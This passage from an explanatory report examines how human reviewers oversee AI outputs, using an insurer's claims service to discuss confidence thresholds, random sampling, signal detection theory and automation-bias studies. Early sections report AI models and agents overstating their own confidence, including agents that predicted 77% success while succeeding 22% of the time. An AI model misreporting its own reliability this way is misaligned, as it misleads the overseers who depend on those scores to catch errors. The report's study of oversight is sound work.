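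Calibration also varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, scored 0.367.

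Models report too much confidence in their answers partly because of how developers ask for the figure. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as a user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on the method of asking. Presenting the answer as a user's before asking for a score reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

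AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, can be further off when they predict their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. The predictions were best calibrated when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs in the work.

Miscalibration does less harm if the insurer reviews the 540 least certain outputs, because then only the order of the scores matters. If every score is nine points too high, the same claims are still at the bottom. But the order can also be wrong. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted whether they would refuse a request, and 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions had the highest confidence rating. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed most of these errors.

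### Confident errors

Even with well-calibrated scores, a confidence rule doesn't send every error to a reviewer. If 500 of the insurer's 10,000 daily outputs are wrong and the rule sends 300 of these to handlers, who catch 60%, the handlers miss 120 errors and never see the other 200.

| | Sent to a handler | Used directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 200 | 500 |
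| Errors caught | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Errors left | 120 | 200 | 320 |

The service catches 36% of its errors overall, because 60% of them reach a handler and she stops 60% of those. Reviewing the other 8,800 outputs would cost £35,200 and prevent about £24,000 of losses, so under Chow's rule the service accepts the 200 confident errors among them. That may be acceptable if those errors are scattered at random, but if they fall mainly on one group of policyholders, that group gets most of the unreviewed mistakes.

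Unfamiliar cases are a likely source of confident errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A low confidence score is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but an unfamiliar input may still score high. For example, an insurer's service trained on boiler claims may return a confident label for a leaking heat pump, so the insurer needs a separate check for unfamiliar claims.

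Developers with access to a model's internal states can also use them to choose which outputs to review. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these states contain usable information about the model's own accuracy, but that its stated confidence barely reflects it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads internal states, to select financial answers for review. For models that tended to commit too firmly to an answer, the probe caught more errors than any method based on the output alone when 10% to 30% of answers were reviewed. It did no better for Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were already informative. An insurer that buys its scores through an API can't run such a probe itself, but the provider may be able to.

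*The Checking Problem* (2026) advises regulated firms to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, rather than how accurate it is. It also suggests running the same input three times during a trial, which costs almost nothing and reveals unstable answers.

### How selection affects the reviewer

A confidence rule sends reviewers the cases the model is least sure of, and people often find those cases hard too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) worked with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which wind and heat often trigger when no animal is there. They estimated that having people check only the 1% of photographs the model was least sure of would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. The selection worked well, since the model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and only 57.7%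 of those it passed on.

The researchers then showed 198 people a selection of the photographs that the model had passed on. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. At those rates, human review would raise accuracy on the difficult photographs from 57.7% to only about 60%. Trained experts might do better than these online recruits. Even so, the rate at which an insurer's handlers catch errors in ordinary claims may not hold for the claims in the queue.

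Reviewers also draw conclusions from the fact that a case has reached them. Bondi's participants did slightly better when they knew the model had deferred (61.9% against 58.4%), perhaps because they concentrated harder. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less helpful effect in a study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated simulated patients who could have any combination of three conditions. The software showed some predictions and replaced others with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

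When the software withheld its prediction for a condition, clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment hardly changed. Overall accuracy was still higher when wrong predictions were withheld (55%) than when they were shown (50%). The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the rest, but the groups also differed in age and training.

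Working through a low-confidence queue for a long time could have a similar effect. In the table, a quarter of the outputs sent to handlers are wrong. A handler who learns to expect this may keep overturning a quarter of them after the provider has improved the service, and most of her changes would then be false overrides. The insurer can reduce this risk by mixing unmarked ordinary claims into the queue.

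### What a random sample finds

The insurer can draw those ordinary claims at random from the 8,800 outputs it would otherwise use without review. Every confident error then has the same chance of being in the sample, regardless of its score, its size or whether the policyholder would complain. Reviewers can therefore find kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of choosing cases for review in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Reviewing only the cases the AI flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to their target, even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. Better flagging can't close this gap because the AI can't detect some types of error.

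The insurer can also use the sample to test the confidence scores. It can group the sampled claims by score and compare each group's stated confidence with the share of outputs that turn out to be right. It can do the same by language, claim type and model version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment, and comparing people's verdicts with the automated monitor's at each risk level.

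The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. In the table, about 2.3% of the outputs used directly are wrong, so a daily sample of 200 should contain four or five errors and take under seven hours to review. After one day, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to over 4%, a range too wide to be much use. After 20 days, the estimate should be within about half a percentage point of the true rate.

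Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If handlers catch only 60% of the errors in the sample, the insurer will measure 1.4% instead of 2.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers agreed with expert labels better than a single reviewer did, by about three points on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. An insurer can more easily afford several reviewers per claim for 200 claims than for 1,200. If most confident errors in the sample are slow-leak refusals based on blurred photographs, the insurer can start sending all such refusals to a handler, whatever their scores.

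## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Human review stops a wrong output only if the reviewer objects to it, and reviewers often don't. In experiments, radiologists and physicians have followed wrong suggestions even with the evidence in front of them. A reviewer might accept a wrong output because she can't tell it from a right one, or because she suspects a problem but decides her doubt isn't strong enough to act on. The insurer's records look the same in both cases, since the wrong output goes through.

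### Review as a detection task

Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, which analyses yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence, such as deciding whether you have seen a face before. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to spot an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

For a claims handler, the question is whether the label on her screen is wrong. Each file leaves her with some amount of doubt. Wrong labels cause more doubt on average than right ones, but the amounts overlap, because a correct refusal may come with a confusing invoice and a wrong one with a tidy file. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, and it measures how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones. Her *criterion* is the amount of doubt at which she overrides the label. Both follow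 from the catch rate, *c*, and the false override rate, *f*:

sensitivity: *d′* = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

criterion: *k* = −[z(*c*) + z(*f*)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If *d′* is 0, the reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. If *k* is 0, her criterion is neutral, and a higher *k* means she needs more doubt before she objects. The formulas assume that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs.

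An example in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows how the share of right answers can mislead. Two people try to pick out faces they have seen before from a set in which half the faces are new. One is right 84% of the time and the other 74%. The second person recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a *d′* of 2, so they are equally good at telling old faces from new ones, but the second is more willing to say a face is familiar.

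The handler described earlier who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 2.1. The one who catches the same 40% but wrongly changes 3% has a *d′* of about 1.6. A handler who approves everything has a criterion too high to measure, and nobody can work out her sensitivity from her record. She might spot most of the errors if she had a reason to object.

### What shifts a reviewer's judgement

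The rarity of errors raises the criterion, and up to a point it should. A handler who wants as few errors as possible should override a label only if what she sees in the file is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely with a wrong label as with a right one, where *e* is the AI's error rate. If half the labels are wrong, any evidence that favours an error is enough. If 5% are wrong, the evidence has to be 19 times as likely with a wrong label. For a handler with a *d′* of 2, the best possible policy gives these rates:

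| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her skill is the same in every row. When the service errs 1% of the time, she ends up with the fewest wrong labels by letting through nine in ten of its errors, because acting on weaker doubts would spoil more correct labels than it fixed wrong ones. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If a missed error does five times the harm of a spoiled correct label, the best catch rate at a 5% error rate rises from 32% to 63%, and the best false override rate rises to 4.8%.

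Rare errors can also lower reviewers' sensitivity, because people look less carefully for something they seldom find. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that if AI models rarely err, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors there are. A handler who stops opening the invoices can no longer tell a burst pipe from a slow leak, even if she is good at reading invoices.

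A record of good performance has similar effects. It is evidence that errors are rare, so a reviewer can reasonably require stronger grounds before objecting to a system that has been right for months. This becomes a problem when the system or the claims change and the record no longer applies. If her threshold for objecting suits an error rate of 1% but the real rate has risen to 20%, she catches 10% of the errors instead of the 62% she could catch.

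Seeing the suggestion first can shift both quantities. A handler who reads "refuse" before she looks at the photograph may see an old leak in a stain she would otherwise have found unclear, which lowers her sensitivity. The label also changes her task from choosing between paying and refusing to just agreeing or objecting, and she may feel that objecting needs a reason. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Laypeople did the same, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

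### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published one of the clearest experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts mammograms by how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

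| Readers | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | *d′* | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 | 29% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, treating each group's averages as if they came from a single reader. Inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating after 20.3% of correct suggestions and corrected 19.8% of wrong ones. Their *d′* of about zero suggests that they could hardly tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, so being more willing to object would not have helped them much. Their real sensitivity was probably somewhat higher, because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category is not counted as having caught the error.

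If the radiologists had accepted all 40 suggestions, they would have been wrong on 30% of the mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers were wrong more often than that, and even the most experienced group's error rate was only about one percentage point lower.

Sánchez cautions that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. These differences could distort the result, possibly in opposite directions. Radiologists might try harder when a patient's health is at stake, but they would also meet errors less often and so have less reason to look for them. Problems are seldom as rare in experiments as they are in practice. In the ordinary arm of a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related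 to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a high share of cancers affects radiologists by giving them a set in which half the women had cancer.

Correct suggestions helped inexperienced readers reach 79.7%, so that figure also doesn't show how well they would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' ratings were "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 cases with AI and 19 of 30 without it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The groups were tiny, but the wrong marks evidently led the less experienced readers to suspect aneurysms they would not have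 suspected on their own.

Reviewers also miss problems that the AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with AI. Wrong prompts also changed where the readers looked, but correct ones did not. This points to lower sensitivity, since a reader who never looks at the right part of the image cannot judge whether it shows cancer. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening.

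### Planted errors and trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested physicians whose training might be expected to protect them from accepting wrong outputs. In mid-2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

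Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by an average of about 28 points. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These differences appeared even though using the AI was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted it.

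The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Another trial with physicians trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an extra prompt to think.

One objection to calling this automation bias is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On that view, the physician would also have followed the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague.

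To tell whether physicians defer to AI in particular or to advice in general, researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong text and tell them that it came from a human expert. If the source made no difference, the physicians would be showing a general deference to advice, whereas following the text more often when they thought an AI had written it would show an added effect of automation. Including a group with no advice would let researchers measure how many of these cases physicians get wrong anyway. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of whatever help good advice would have given.

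Sánchez cites an experiment that included the human-expert control. Physicians received identical incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection. The problem is just as serious for the policyholder, who gets the same wrong letter either way, but the finding affects the remedy. If handlers would defer to any confident second opinion, warning them about AI in particular is unlikely to do much.

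Without a comparison group working without AI, researchers can also mistake ordinary errors for automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of residents reading breast images, classes an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

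### When the system gets worse

Reviewers also have to deal with systems that break, for example after a faulty update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 people who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

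Each participant heard 40 sounds in four blocks of ten, half of them abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also showed a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they rely on the AI.

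With AI, participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The later sounds don't seem to have been harder, because in the group that answered first, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, even with the mismatched pictures. From the second block on, participants with AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without AI.

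Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two labels, so the 58% is also the share of errors that participants caught. That is much higher than the catch rates in Dratsch's experiment, but participants would have caught more by ignoring the AI.

Few participants noticed that the system was failing. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported one when the researchers asked directly about changes. They could have noticed it from how often they disagreed with the AI. Someone who is right 75% of the time unaided would privately disagree with it on about three of the ten sounds in the first block and on seven or eight in the last.

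Participants may have blamed such disagreements on their own mistakes. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers fell although the answers were as good as before. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves before they questioned the AI. In the procedure as described, participants did not learn the right answer after each sound, so they could not check whether they or the AI had been wrong.

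Cognitive forcing, in which people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, didn't help. The researchers had expected it to make people better at resisting wrong recommendations, but in the last block the group that answered first was right on 52% of the sounds, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With ten sounds per person and 24 people in each group, the reversal could easily fail to appear in another sample. The result is still at odds with the idea that seeing the recommendation first is the main problem, since people can form their own view and still abandon it when the AI disagrees.

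The researchers also list reasons for caution about the whole experiment. The decline was fast and always came in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine or other clinical information. Doctors on a ward might do worse than the participants did, because real malfunctions may be subtler and the doctors have other demands on their time.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether oversight works. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and at least as well as the person alone. Participants failed the first test in the first block, where the AI was right on 90% of the sounds and participants were right on 81%. They failed the second test in the other three blocks.

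### Rejecting good advice

To reach 81% in the first block, participants must have overturned between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how many wrong ones they caught. Researchers call this under-reliance. One form of it is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. Five radiology societies mention both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

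Physicians with access to a language model may also fail to benefit from it. Sánchez reports a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure which. They were writing their own diagnoses rather than approving the model's, so the result is only indirect evidence about review.

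*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

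The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI to work alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a series of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
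|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In signal detection terms, someone who can identify birds has high sensitivity to the AI's mistakes about birds. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. If this explanation is right, review is least reliable where the AI outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also where the organisation has the strongest reason to use it. Bainbridge saw much the same difficulty in asking a plant operator to check a computer that did the job better than the operator could.

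The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options, such as "pay" and "refuse" (*g* = −0.27). When people created things such as text or images, the estimated effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but too uncertain to rule out zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments may not resemble everyday workplaces, and their AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems outperform people at more tasks, so adding a person may now make results worse in more review steps.

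Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this evidence makes people look worse than they are, because most of the experiments gave participants no chance to learn. They reanalysed the same set of papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

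When people received feedback on the right answer, they and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with slightly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.17). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help people only if they can find out when similar explanations turned out to be wrong. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and other differences between the experiments could account for them.

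### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The highest-risk calls also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

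A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they picked more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigators' later findings suggest that the workers were right to investigate more of the calls whose scores were too low. The county went on to provide services in more than half of those investigated cases, compared with 15% of the other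 investigated cases in that band.

Workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not sending investigators, and 43% of the mandatory labels that were mistaken. They were very willing to override these labels, even though that meant going to a supervisor, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing which ones to override. Some of the overrides that look wrong may have been sound decisions, because the county can't investigate every family and the score covers only one of the things workers have to consider.

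The workers probably didn't know that the tool was faulty. They could make good decisions from the call itself without realising that the score was wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Schlicker's participants also corrected many wrong recommendations without noticing that the system had failed. A deployer therefore can't rely on reviewers to report a malfunction, even when they are preventing some of its effects.

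Unlike Dratsch's radiologists, who often followed wrong suggestions, these workers had evidence of their own, which might partly explain why they resisted wrong scores. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct values when the tool had misread them. The radiologists could check the suggestion only against the mammogram, which was hard for the less experienced ones to interpret. Michigan's fraud staff had even less to check against if they worked from the same averaged wages as the computer. The workers' success may therefore be limited to errors caused by bad data, in cases where the reviewer has the correct data.

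The form of the output could also matter. A radiologist could enter a suggested category unchanged, but a worker who saw a risk score of 13 still had to decide whether to send an investigator. The scoring tool also gave no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had summarised the family's history, workers might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records.

They also point to the kind of task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether a scan contains an aneurysm. Studies have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best prediction is often wrong. The hotline score is a forecast, so workers may have expected it to be wrong in individual cases. The hotline decisions also had real consequences, whereas misreading a mammogram in the experiment affected nobody.

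De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions because they studied decisions that workers had already made. They emphasized the workers' experience in particular. The workers had time to look at the records, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to reach a decision without a score. The study does not show whether people who joined the hotline later, and had always worked with a score, would override it as readily.

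## Time pressure, caseload and loss of practice

The Allegheny call screeners had time to open a family's records, but reviewers with long queues may not. A claims handler with 420 minutes a day for reviewing can spend 8.4 minutes on each of 50 claims, but only about 50 seconds on each of 500. In 50 seconds she can read the label and look at the photograph, but she is unlikely to find the plumber's invoice and compare it with the policy.

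### How a longer queue changes the result

The formula for the error rate after review, *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, shows how this haste can increase errors. Suppose the claims service is wrong 5% of the time, and the handler wrongly changes 1% of correct labels however fast she works. The catch rates in this table are invented to show what could happen as she speeds up. Her time costs £25 an hour.

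| Claims a day | Time per claim | Catch rate | Errors left per 10,000 claims | Cost of review per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | None | None | 500 | £0 |
| 50 | 8.4 minutes | 60% | 295 | £35,000 |
| 100 | 4.2 minutes | 40% | 395 | £17,500 |
| 250 | 1.7 minutes | 20% | 495 | £7,000 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | 10% | 545 | £3,500 |

At a catch rate of 19%, the handler stops 95 errors and adds 95 of her own, so review doesn't change the total number of errors. Below that rate, the insurer would make fewer mistakes if it used the labels without review.

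Reviewing more claims doesn't make up for the lower catch rate. On balance, she removes about one error a day at either 50 or 100 claims a day, but adds more than two at 500.

A hurried handler might instead approve everything, which would make her review useless and put the insurer back at 500 errors. If she keeps changing labels on weak evidence, her review does harm. In signal detection terms, a handler who changes labels on weak evidence has lost sensitivity, while one who approves everything has raised her criterion.

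### Why hurried reviewers catch less

The simplest reason time pressure weakens review is that reviewers look at less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which deadline stress narrowed people's attention, so that they used less of the information in front of them. For example, if the invoice is the ninth document in the file, a handler who stops after the third decides without seeing it.

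The AI's suggestion is also a shortcut. People start from the first piece of information they get and adjust away from it as they think, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Under time pressure they may stop adjusting sooner, and Swaroop and colleagues expect the same to happen when the starting point is an AI recommendation. Relying on the suggestion is often sensible because most labels are right, but a handler who does so won't correct the wrong ones, which the review is meant to catch.

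Divided attention is another problem, such as when the handler answers the phone while working through the queue. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking. It also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify, so taking away the handler's phone may help but not solve the problem.

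Vigilance can decline over a shift even if the caseload stays the same. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Bainbridge's warning that operators cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour comes from the same line of research.

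Mackworth's task most resembles that of a supervisor on the loop who watches refusals go by. A handler has to act on every claim, which may keep her more alert, though hundreds of similar files with few errors could also dull her attention. Most experiments on AI and deadlines are too short to settle this. Participants in Swaroop's experiment worked for 20 minutes, so the results can't show how they would have done in the sixth hour.

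### Experiments with a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues asked members of the public to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could work out the best answer from the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 70%.

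Two clocks on the screen created time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when that time ran out, though participants could take longer. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. Among those who saw the recommendation straight away, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had worked with the clocks on tended to keep working quickly after they were turned off, which may have hidden part of the effect of time pressure. This also suggests that a handler who gets used to hurrying in a busy week might not slow down when the queue shortens.

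The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with the clocks or without them.

| | Score, without clocks → with | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | Not applicable |
| Recommendation shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Person answers first, then sees the recommendation | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

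When participants saw the recommendation first, the rise in over-reliance was statistically significant. They rejected 59% of the bad recommendations without the clocks and 41% with them. The share of errors they avoided was probably lower, since someone who rejects a bad recommendation can still choose another wrong medicine. Over-reliance rose less among people who answered before seeing the recommendation. It did not rise in another group, which received a random mix of the two kinds of help and no help. Over-reliance in that group was 50% without the clocks and 44% with them.

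People with AI worked much faster and their scores barely fell, while people without AI lost 15 points. AI help may therefore be worth having for a hospital or insurer that has to hurry anyway, even though it increases over-reliance. The hurried participants still scored slightly higher than the AI alone, but they were checking a poor system, which is easier to improve on than one that is right 95% of the time.

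The deadline affected people differently. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how often they followed bad recommendations. Under time pressure, the half who followed fewer outperformed both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half outperformed people without AI but did not clearly beat the AI alone. This difference partly results from how the halves were defined, because following bad recommendations lowers the score. But people's behaviour in the first ten minutes also predicted which half they were in for the last ten, so the difference was at least stable over a session. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted it.

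The effect also depends on when the person runs short of time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Having less time to form the first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, according to the summary by Swaroop and colleagues. Having less time for the final decision usually made them rely on it less. They tended to stick to their first answers, and changing an answer takes time. Together the two studies suggest that hurried people keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see its label first and their own if they have to answer first.

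Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone, and at least two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

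The researchers counted a case as automation bias if an expert's estimate was on the right side of a 25% threshold when the expert worked alone, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers could only describe this difference because 19 cases in each condition were too few to test it.

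The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with Swaroop's 59%. Some of the 38 cases may not be automation bias, because people often give slightly different estimates when they see the same image twice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. But the AI led experts to correct a mistake about the threshold in 29 cases, fewer than the 38 in which they abandoned a right answer.

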